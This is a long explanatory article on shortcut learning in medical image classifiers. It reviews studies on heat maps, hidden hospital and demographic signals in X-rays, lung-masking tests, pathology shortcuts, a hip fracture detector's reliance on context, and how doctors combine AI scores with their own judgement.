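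SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes, was very good at finding the tag but weak at finding the lines. Attri-Net, a network built to base its predictions on maps that people can inspect, gave the most balanced results. Methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did poorly. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, highlighted the artefact about as strongly whether or not the network had learned to use it.

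Sun and colleagues knew which artefact to look for and where it was, but a hospital checking a new detector would know neither. They also cite one earlier study in which many methods revealed a misleading background in pictures of birds and dogs, but another in which four gradient-based methods failed to reveal shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees.

A more basic problem is that heat maps may highlight whatever stands out in an image. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a translucent watermark. In a second version, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. Networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, as shown by their AUC falling from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

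The researchers then applied five heat-map methods and measured how much importance each map assigned to the watermarked area. Whether the test photo had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, compared with at most 3% for whether the watermark had been linked to the animal in training. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked photos, and they resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

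The maps barely reflected whether a network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, which is what someone looking for shortcuts wants to know. Some of the highlighting may still have been accurate, because a watermark can affect a network that has learned nothing about it. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photos had one (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90).

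Clark and colleagues did not test X-rays, but their result bears on the COVID-19 detectors because one of their five methods was Integrated Gradients, and DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of it. Side markers are bright and have sharp edges, so a map might highlight them whatever the network had learned. DeGrave and colleagues had checked their maps on 100 films. Replacing the most important 10% of pixels changed the output more than replacing random ones, which is evidence that those pixels mattered. The marker swap is still better evidence that the network had linked a style of marker with COVID-19.

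### Heat maps as a warning of individual errors

Hospitals might also use heat maps to catch individual mistakes, on the theory that a doctor will distrust an answer if the map highlights the wrong place. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH films and tested them on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 Stanford findings, the peak of the heat map fell inside the finding 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the finding 88.8% of the time.

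The researchers then measured how strongly each heat map was concentrated on the chest, and checked whether this helped to separate correct positive answers from false alarms. For the better network, the measure had an AUC of 0.48 on NIH films, no better than guessing. A simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's score and its cut-off, had an AUC of 0.65. Adding the heat-map measure to a warning system based on confidence brought no meaningful improvement at any site. In Hanoi it made the system worse for one network, because concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

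This study examined single errors, and a map that is useless for those could still help a developer notice a pattern across hundreds of films. The study's measure would also miss a shortcut inside the chest, because a network that relied on chest drains, for example, could produce maps concentrated in the right region.

### A search for the shortcut inside the network

Heat maps show which pixels influenced a network's output, but not which part of the network was responsible. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi tried to find that part. A vision transformer is a type of network that divides an image into small squares. It contains *attention heads*, each of which determines how much information to draw from each square.

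The researchers examined all 144 heads of one such network on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. One head stood out because it could put 35% of its attention on a single square. In 62% of the X-rays, it gave more than twice as much attention to the top left corner, where labels often appear, as to the centre. When they digitally painted over that corner, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half on average in the affected X-rays and did not change in the others.

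This is good evidence that the head responds to text or something similar in the corner, but it only weakly supports a medical shortcut, because the network had been trained on everyday photographs and could not have learned from them that a hospital label predicts disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that further training may entrench the shortcut, but training on 200 films raised the number of affected films only from 123 to 125.

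The researchers also switched off the head in a related network that had been trained to diagnose chest X-rays. If the head carried a shortcut, switching it off should have changed more diagnoses in the films where it had focused on the corner. It changed 4.9% of the diagnoses in those films and 5.2% in the others. Switching off three suspect heads changed 9.8% in the first group and 11.7% in the second.

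Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the shortcut survives. Their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the corner text had little effect on the diagnoses. They measured how painting over the text changed the head's attention, but not how it changed the diagnosis, which would have been a more direct test.

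## Signals in X-rays that people cannot see

Swapping a side marker or painting over a corner works only for a cue that someone has noticed and can locate. Many signals in an X-ray have no particular location. Networks have identified the hospital from a tiny patch in the middle of the film, and the patient's recorded race from images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

A pneumonia detector does not necessarily use every signal that a network can learn to read from an X-ray. A signal is *present* if the image carries information about, for example, the hospital, whether or not anyone can extract it. It is *recoverable* if a network can learn to read it, which researchers usually check by training a network to predict the hospital instead of the disease. It is *used* if a detector's disease score depends on it. To show use, researchers have to change the signal or hold it constant,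 and check whether the score or the errors change.

### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling set networks a task that ought to be impossible. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes their study, published in Scientific Reports, in which networks predicted from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. The films came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research collection with more than 25,000 knee X-rays by ZME Science's count. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the researchers used ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network, and its AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (ZME Science gives these figures as accuracies of 63% and 73%, which is a different measure.)

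A knee X-ray contains signals that may correlate with what the patient drinks, even though the knee itself doesn't show it. Networks could identify the patient's sex from these X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. An earlier paper from the same team, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), found that the patients and their outcomes differed considerably from one site to another.

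Modest differences of this kind would be enough. If a network perfectly recognises one yes-or-no trait and nothing else, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in how common the trait is in the two groups. A trait 26 percentage points more common among people who avoid beans would give 0.63. For beer, an AUC of 0.73 would require a difference of 46 points. That is a lot for one trait, but a network can combine several. Health Imaging calls the patterns bogus, but they may well reflect real statistical differences between people who avoid beer and people who drink it, even though they are not facts about knees.

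The researchers tried to remove the cues that came from equipment and sites, but had little success. Hill said that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had previously ignored. Networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The study is a strong warning to anyone hoping to discover new medical signs this way. If a network can predict beer avoidance from a knee X-ray, a similar score for something plausible, such as future knee pain, is poor evidence that the knee itself shows a sign of it. A heat map wouldn't prove that it does, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with heat maps too.

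The study does not show that a network trained to detect arthritis relies on the site or the year. In the paper's words, learning to spot a variable "merely establishes potential". The scores also don't show which cues the beer network used. One way to test for sex, race and site would be to compare drinkers and abstainers who match on all three. If the AUC fell to 0.5, those cues would account for all of the network's performance above chance.

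### The hospital in 64 pixels

The networks in the 2018 pneumonia study could identify the hospital from many separate parts of a film. Compton and colleagues tested how small a part could be. They cut a square from the centre of each film, enlarged it to the normal input size and trained a network to identify which of four collections it came from: Boston, Stanford, the NIH or a Spanish hospital. With equal numbers of films from each, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network was right 99.4% of the time with a square 128 pixels wide, 90.4% with 32 pixels and 73.0% with 8. An 8-by-8 square is about a thousandth of the image and contains no lettering or image border, and hardly any anatomy, but it was enough to distinguish the Boston and Stanford films from the NIH and Spanish ones with 99.6% accuracy.

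The researchers also examined networks trained to detect diseases. From the networks' internal features, a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly, but the disease with only 70% to 80% accuracy. It could identify even hospitals whose films the network had not trained on, which the network had no opportunity to link with a disease. Compton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a network with random, untrained parameters tended to group films by scanner. Information about the hospital seems to pass through a network unless something removes it, so finding it inside a detector is weak evidence that the detector uses it as a shortcut.

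Better evidence came from adding a second hospital's films to the training data. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should become more accurate on A's films with pneumonia and B's films without it, and less accurate on the rest. The researchers tried 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnostic labels. In 47 of them, adding the second hospital's films lowered accuracy on the group the network classified least accurately. In 37 of those, accuracy rose where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell where it gives the wrong one.

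The 37 cases are good evidence that the networks used information about which hospital a film came from. Adding films from a hospital with little pneumonia might also make a network less likely to answer "pneumonia" for any film. But that would raise accuracy on films without pneumonia and lower it on films with pneumonia at both hospitals, which differs from the pattern in the 37 cases.

Adding films from a second hospital tended to do more harm when the disease was rarer there than at the first. The effect also varied by disease. Networks trained to detect an enlarged heart nearly always benefited from the extra films, while those for pneumonia seldom did and often got much worse. As with Zech's heat maps, a possible reason is that pneumonia is harder to see. Some of the benefit came from having more films. When the researchers kept the total number fixed, including the second hospital's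 films did harm in 51% of combinations instead of 43%.

In the 47 cases where adding films from a second hospital hurt performance, discarding films until the disease was equally common at both hospitals helped in 45, but the result beat training on one hospital alone in only 33. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's films had already helped, balancing hurt performance in 26, probably because it discarded useful films.

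### Chest X-rays with the lungs covered

If signals are spread over the whole film, a network might predict pneumonia even with the lungs hidden. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 films from a Spanish hospital. They blacked out the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also hid the lungs' shape and much of what lies between them. In other versions, they blacked out everything except the lungs. They trained separate networks on each version and on the whole films.

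When a rectangle covered the lungs in both the training and test X-rays, the network still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple formula using the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60, so the network was getting more information from the edges of the film than those three facts. A radiology resident with five years' experience found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in a small sample of the covered films. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

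This shows that the pneumonia label can be predicted from the parts of the film outside the lungs. To see whether an ordinary detector uses that information, we can look at the networks trained on whole films. For all five conditions tested, these networks did better on films with the lungs removed than on films showing only the lungs, cut out along their outline. On the cut-out lungs, their AUC for pneumonia was close to chance.

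The first half of that result is good evidence that the networks used signals outside the lungs, because their scores still tracked the label after the lungs were removed. The second half is weaker evidence. The networks had never been given lungs cut out against a black background, and the artificial edges may have interfered with their predictions. Their scores improved considerably when the researchers left a whole rectangle around the lungs visible.

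On NIH films, the networks trained on whole Spanish films had an AUC of 0.62 for pneumonia, and those trained on films with the lungs covered had 0.52 to 0.55. Signals outside the lungs may therefore have been specific to the Spanish collection. However, the NIH films were whole, so the networks trained on covered films were also tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. Even those trained on the lungs alone had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.59.

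Covering the relevant region can also fail to reveal a shortcut inside it. The researchers ran the same tests on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. With the disc covered, networks did about as badly as guessing, and with only the disc visible, they had an AUC of 0.78, so they seemed to be using the right region. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

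### Recognising recorded race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. The researchers treat race as a social category, distinct from genetic ancestry. Radiologists generally believe that X-rays don't show a patient's race. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the networks' AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98, so they were not relying on features specific to one hospital.

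The researchers then degraded the images in various ways to find out where the signal was.

| Chest film given to the network | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| At least 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | 0.94 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Areas highlighted by heat maps covered | At least 0.67 |
| Shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | Better than chance |

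The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of a film as with the whole film. They also continued to do well on films filtered to leave only fine texture, even when the study's radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

No obvious explanation accounts for the networks' ability to predict race from X-rays. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. The signal may still be a mixture of many weaker ones. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later studies in which a network could predict race from the distribution of grey levels alone, and in which technical settings such as the X-ray view contributed a great deal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on heart ultrasound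 could predict age and sex at other institutions but not race, and that any success they had with race came through confounders.

A signal can be present in X-rays even when a model can't learn it from the available data. Jabbour and colleagues predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.79). Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the low score, but Jabbour's Michigan dataset had only 1,296 patients, while Gichoya's had tens of thousands.

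Gichoya and colleagues tested only whether AI models could recover a patient's race from medical images, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities in performance. Their experiments therefore don't support their claim that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups.

### Do disease detectors use demographic signals?

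Jabbour and colleagues showed that a detector will use the patient's sex if sex matches the diagnosis perfectly in training. In ordinary data the link is much weaker, and there is less evidence that detectors use such traits. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease detector on Boston films, left it unchanged, and trained a classifier to predict race from its internal features. The classifier's AUC was 0.64, far below the scores of networks trained to recognise race. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in disease detectors as in a network trained on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to use race for diagnosis.

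Studies have found that detectors miss disease more often in Black patients, though according to Sutariya and Petersen, these gaps tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. A gap can arise even if a detector doesn't use demographic signals as a shortcut. Suppose it catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, whoever the patient is. It then misses 30% of all cases in a group where half are mild, but 18% in a group where a fifth are mild. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) likewise attributes such differences to the single cut-off that a detector applies to everyone.

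The best evidence that detectors use demographic signals concerns age. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on Boston films, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. They measured how often each network missed disease in different groups, and how well a classifier could recover the patient's age, sex or race from the network's features. The gap in missed disease between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. It tended to be larger in networks from which the classifier could recover age more accurately, with a correlation of 0.82 among networks trained to identify healthy films.

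Yang and colleagues recognise that correlation alone doesn't show that a network uses a signal, so they also tested interventions. Ordinary networks for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in error rates between the two age groups. Methods that removed age information from the features, or gave priority to the worst-served group, could close the gap with little change in overall AUC. However, in networks that label films as healthy, smaller gaps in errors went with larger differences in calibration between groups.

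Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, intervened more directly by altering the output of ready-made image networks so that no linear classifier could recover sex, race or age. They then trained disease classifiers on the altered output. On Stanford X-rays, this narrowed the gap between age groups in how often the classifiers called sick patients healthy. The classifiers had evidently been using something that the procedure removed, though not necessarily age itself. The procedure erased all three attributes together, and it would also have partly erased any sign of disease that varies with age.

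### Whether corrections carry over

A gap between patient groups that a hospital closes on its own films may reappear on films from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston networks on films from other collections and compared the gaps in 16 combinations of disease and patient group. When they compared age groups on fluid around the lungs, networks with small gaps in Boston also had small gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). But in five of the 16 combinations, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak. Overall AUC in Boston was a much more reliable guide to AUC elsewhere.

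Another example goes in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, a network misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Across 42 combinations of outside collection, disease and patient group, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average when they chose the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group than when they chose the one with the smallest gap in the original collection. This rule is useful for a developer who has no outside films, but it holds only on average, and some networks chosen this way will still have large gaps.

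Sutariya and Petersen tried something simpler, which was to remove parts of the film before training. They compared whole films with films where they had blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, and with films cropped to a rectangle containing the lungs. All the networks trained on Boston films, and these are the results at Stanford:

| Training and test films | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
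|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Surroundings blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a rectangle | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race, yet the difference in performance between racial groups stayed the same, so the removed information apparently did not cause it. Cropping slightly narrowed the differences at Stanford, but in Boston it left race just as recoverable and slightly widened them. The researchers conclude that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning. However, they mainly measured how recoverable race was, and the blackout result is a reason not to treat that as a measure of shortcut learning.

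### Shortcuts in cancer pathology

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes signals that the laboratory leaves in these slides, such as small differences in the colour or amount of stain. But a model can also use a real feature of the tumour as a shortcut.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues in Nature Biomedical Engineering. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, bowel, lung and womb cancers, and tested networks that predict a tumour's molecular features from its appearance. One such feature is a mutation in the gene BRAF, which often occurs with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors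 in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising the instability, without detecting any effect of the mutation itself.

To find out whether networks depended on such cues, the researchers measured accuracy within groups of tumours that shared a cue. If all the tumours in a group have the instability, recognising it cannot help a network tell them apart. Accuracy fell substantially within such groups, including breast cancers that were all high-grade, meaning that their cells looked very abnormal. Some of the fall may have occurred because the tumours in each group were more alike and so harder to distinguish, but it is still evidence that the networks used these cues, which the knee study could not provide.

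The researchers also compared the networks with tumour grade, which pathologists already record. On some tasks, grade alone predicted the molecular feature with about 75% accuracy, compared with just over 80% for the networks. Doctors use these features to choose drugs, so errors matter most for patients whose tumours don't follow the usual pattern, such as those with the instability but no BRAF mutation. Minhas says the networks should not replace molecular tests.

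## The hip fracture detector and whether using context is a fault

The Warwick researchers compared tumours that shared a cue, so that recognising the cue could not help. Badgeley, Zech, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already applied the same idea to hip X-rays in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Their fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test, but only 0.52, about the same as guessing, when the broken and unbroken hips came from similar patients whom the hospital had handled similarly.

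The detector had evidently learned which patients tend to break a hip and how the hospital treats them. Both kinds of information predict fractures, so it isn't obvious that using them was a mistake.

### Matching the broken and unbroken hips

The researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers also had five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the hospital process, including the scanner, the department, the technician and the delay between order and X-ray. Classifiers could predict all of these from the image better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly, and recognised orders that a doctor had marked as priority (AUC 0.79) about as well as they did fractures.

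To find out what the fracture detector relied on, the researchers left it unchanged and varied the test. A program matched each of the 207 fracture films in the test set with the film of an unbroken hip whose recorded facts were most similar, using each film only once. In the preprint of the same title, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) also give the error rates, at cut-offs that barely differed between tests.

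| Unbroken hips in the test | AUC | Fractures caught | False alarms among unbroken hips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| Random selection | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all five patient facts | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on hospital process too | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

If the broken and unbroken hips have the same mix of scanners, departments and patients, these factors raise both groups' scores equally. Any remaining difference between the groups' scores has to come from the bone, or from something nobody recorded. Every test used the same fractures, so the share of them that the detector caught hardly changed. False alarms rose because the detector also gave high scores to unbroken hips from patients who resembled the fracture patients.

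Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem, which is worrying because the largest public X-ray collections have no record of the hospital process.

The test slightly underestimates how well a detector that uses both bone and context can read the bone, because differences in context still add noise to the ranking. The 95% interval for the last AUC, 0.46 to 0.58, is also compatible with a weak signal from the bone. Still, most of the detector's original performance, an AUC of 0.78, clearly came from something other than the bone.

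This doesn't mean that fracture detectors in general ignore bones. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs. They shrank each film to 299 by 299 pixels, condensed the network's output into ten numbers and trained only a final layer on those numbers, with 572 fracture films. The scanner's model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. Shrinking the films and condensing the output may have erased thin fracture lines.

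They ran the same test on the Adelaide hip detector that had missed a tenth of subtle fractures, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That detector first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its developers also had about twice as many training films, 12% of them with fractures. Adelaide had fewer recorded facts to match on, but unmatched context is unlikely to explain a score of 0.99. A detector that looks at the bone can still have other faults. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes an audit of a detector for fractures of the upper thigh bone that did exceptionally well on outside films but made troubling errors on unusual anatomy.

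### Why a statistician would use the scanner

At Mount Sinai, the hospital process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, well above the image detector (0.78) and the patient facts (0.79). Doctors send patients with a suspected fracture to particular departments and mark their orders as urgent, so these variables reflect a good deal of medical judgement. Anyone who only wanted to predict fractures would want to include them.

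Other medical predictions rely on context too. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* describes a model that uses only national registries to estimate the risk of a future hip fracture for Swedes aged 50 and over. It predicted fractures in the following year with an AUC of 0.89, without anyone examining the patients for it. Badgeley and colleagues cite a study of laboratory tests which found that, for 68% of the tests that had any link with mortality, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

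A person or program that combines evidence correctly can't do worse on average by having more of it. In the artificial groups that Zech and colleagues built, the networks that could use a film's hospital of origin as evidence did better on new films from the same two hospitals. A detector used only at the hospital where it was trained might keep that advantage indefinitely. Badgeley and colleagues think a program that makes decisions on its own, such as one that screens for diabetic eye disease, can benefit from context, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows it does so.

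I find no statistical principle that makes a fracture line better evidence than a scanner if both predict equally well.

However, the hospital knew the scanner, the department and the urgency before anyone looked at the image, and adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve on their AUC of 0.89. A hospital could get this information more accurately from its own records.

### When the hospital changes its routine

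Context predicts fractures only as long as the hospital keeps working the same way. Among emergency patients who had a hip X-ray, 4% had a fracture at Mount Sinai in New York and 12% in Adelaide. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that American patients with milder or long-standing complaints may go to the emergency department because they can't afford care elsewhere. A detector that had learned the fracture rate among emergency patients at Mount Sinai would underestimate the risk in Adelaide.

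The same thing could happen within one hospital. If Mount Sinai moved a scanner from the emergency department to an outpatient clinic, the detector would go on treating that scanner's films as emergency films. Delzer and Bender warn that accuracy can drop sharply after such a change, especially for patients who don't fit the old pattern.

This is a good reason for caution, but not for banning context. The Swedish model could also go out of date, and so could a detector that looked only at bones, if the mix of fractures changed. But when a model lists the department as an input, the people who maintain it know what to check after a reorganisation. Nobody who moves a scanner would think to warn the makers of a program that supposedly reads bones. Badgeley and colleagues did not test their detector on films taken after a change in practice, so it is unknown how much harm this would do.

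### Patients who share a context

Guidelines recommend an MRI scan for middle-aged and older patients when doctors strongly suspect a fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, even though a patient's age doesn't show whether the hip is broken. The objection that the scanner reveals nothing about this particular patient's hip would, taken literally, rule out using age and much else.

The objection is more convincing when it is about what doctors need from an X-ray. Suppose three elderly patients arrive in the same emergency department after a fall and are X-rayed on the same machine. Their context is nearly identical, so it can't help the doctor decide which of them has a broken hip. For this decision, the matched AUC of 0.52 is the relevant figure, and the ordinary AUC of 0.78 is misleading. A detector like this could also falsely reassure doctors about a patient who breaks a hip in unlikely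 circumstances, such as a younger outpatient who hasn't reported a fall.

### Counting the same risk twice

The most serious problem occurs when a doctor combines the score with what they already know. A priority order, for example, often reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture. If the detector recognises priority orders, its score partly repeats that suspicion but looks like a second opinion.

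A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a hospital X-rays equal numbers of inpatients and outpatients, and 40% of the inpatients and 10% of the outpatients have pneumonia, for an average of 25%. A film shows a white patch that triples the odds of pneumonia. The pneumonia detector can also tell inpatients from outpatients, and its probabilities are correct. The doctor assumes the score reflects only the lungs, so they judge the strength of the evidence by comparing the score with the hospital average, then use that evidence to update their own estimate for an inpatient or outpatient.

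| | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's odds before the score | 0.67 (40%) | 0.11 (10%) |
| Detector's odds, which are correct | 2.0 (67%) | 0.33 (25%) |
| Detector's odds ÷ average odds of 0.33 | 6 | 1 |
| Doctor's odds after the score | 4.0 (80%) | 0.11 (10%) |

The doctor is too confident about the inpatient, having counted that patient's higher risk twice. The outpatient's case is arguably worse. The detector's 25% matches the hospital average, so the doctor concludes that the film shows nothing of interest and stays at 10%, although there is a suspicious patch and the true risk is 25%. The doctor could have avoided both errors by accepting the detector's probability as it stood, or by dividing the detector's odds by the odds for that type of patient, which gives the correct factor of 3. But the doctor would have to know that the score includes the patient's status to do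 either.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with naive Bayes, a formula that multiplies pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the image score with the patient facts this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together and 0.79 for the patient facts alone. With the hospital variables included, the figures were 0.90, 0.91 and 0.87. Double counting therefore lowered the AUC only slightly in this simulation, and adding the image score still improved on the other facts alone. Part of that improvement may have come from filling gaps in the records, since the department was missing for about a third of the films. But much of the harm from double counting comes from distorting the size of the probabilities, which AUC does not measure.

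### What radiologists do with an AI score

Radiologists seem to treat an AI score as independent evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without the patient's history and with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

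The researchers compared several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, but also gave the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise found that people gave AI advice too little weight. In Agarwal and colleagues' fitted model, the weights on the log odds were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. With those weights, the doctor in the example would estimate 53% for the inpatient and 13% for the outpatient, instead of the correct 67% and 25%. Giving the AI too little weight lowers the inpatient's estimate by more than double counting raises it, but the outpatient's estimate is still far too low. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more, without telling them what its score contains, would raise the inpatient's estimate towards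 80%.

The study doesn't show that doctors count hospital context twice. The overlap could come entirely from the X-ray, which both the radiologist and the AI had seen. If the AI's score had contained much of the patient's history, radiologists given both the score and the history might have done worse than the separate effects of each would suggest, but there was no clear sign of that. The researchers had also told participants, correctly, that the AI used only the X-ray, which would have been equally true of the hip detector.

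Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this kind of overlap does more harm than good. Their key quantity, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. They measure the quality of evidence by its precision, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy. If the doctor treats the two sources as independent, any AI helps when λ is below one half. Above that, the AI helps only if

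AI's precision > (2λ − 1) × (precision of prior knowledge + precision of doctor's evidence)

If prior knowledge and the doctor's evidence are equally precise and λ is three quarters, the AI must be more precise than the doctor to help at all. For the hip detector, λ would be close to 1 for a doctor who knew every fact that Badgeley and colleagues matched on, but few doctors would. They would know about the fall and the urgency, but probably not which scanner's films show the most fractures, so that part of the score would be new to them.

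The formula describes an idealised doctor. Overlap evidently doesn't make every detector useless to real doctors, since some have benefited from a hip fracture detector. In *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, 34 physicians used a detector that was 91% accurate. With its help, the median share of fractures they caught rose from 95% to 99%, and the median share of unbroken hips they correctly cleared from 90% to 95%.

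### When context is a legitimate input

Whether using context is a fault depends on how the detector is used. A program that decides alone can reasonably use the department or the scanner, provided its makers list them as inputs and someone checks the model when the hospital reorganises. If a doctor decides with the help of the detector's score, either the score should leave out the context the doctor will consider separately, or the doctor should know what context it includes and not count it twice.

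Badgeley and colleagues favour models that take the image and the records as separate inputs and show how much each contributed. If such a model raised its estimate of a woman's risk because she was past the menopause, her doctor could lower the estimate on learning that she took hormone replacement therapy. A doctor using the hip detector could not make this kind of correction.

However, giving a network a variable directly doesn't stop it from also inferring that variable from the film. When Janizek and colleagues gave their pneumonia detector the X-ray view as a separate input, its AUC on outside films barely improved. The makers of a combined model would still need to test on matched films whether its image score adds any information about the bone.

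## How clinicians reason about pneumonia, and the asthma error

Doctors usually start diagnosing a patient before anyone takes the X-ray that a detector scores. They weigh the X-ray with other evidence, then decide what to do for the patient. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In the 1990s, models that predicted death from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the data, but if a hospital had acted on it, people could have died.

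### From the first symptoms to a treatment

A patient with pneumonia typically arrives with a cough, a fever or shortness of breath. The doctor asks when it started and what other illnesses the patient has, listens to the chest, and measures temperature, breathing rate and oxygen. This gives a rough estimate of how likely pneumonia is, but seldom a firm answer. *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (Jones, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), the American Thoracic Society's guideline, describes symptoms and signs as "neither sensitive nor specific", meaning that many patients with pneumonia lack them and many without it have them. The standard diagnosis therefore requires both symptoms or signs and an image showing inflammation in the lung. It does not require identifying the microbe, because laboratory tests miss too many infections.

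The doctor reads the film with the earlier estimate in mind and, if possible, compares it with older films. A patch that looked the same a year ago is more likely to be a scar than a new infection. The doctor also considers other explanations, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. If the diagnosis is still unclear, the doctor can order a CT scan, which is slower and more expensive, or reassess the patient the next day.

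The choice of treatment depends on more than the probability of pneumonia. Suppose treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who doesn't have it does harm H. Treatment is then worthwhile on average if

probability of pneumonia > H ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of pneumonia is above 10%. If an antibiotic allergy makes the harm three times as large, the threshold rises to 25%. Two patients with the same X-ray and the same probability can therefore need different treatment. These numbers are invented, and doctors rarely do this calculation explicitly.

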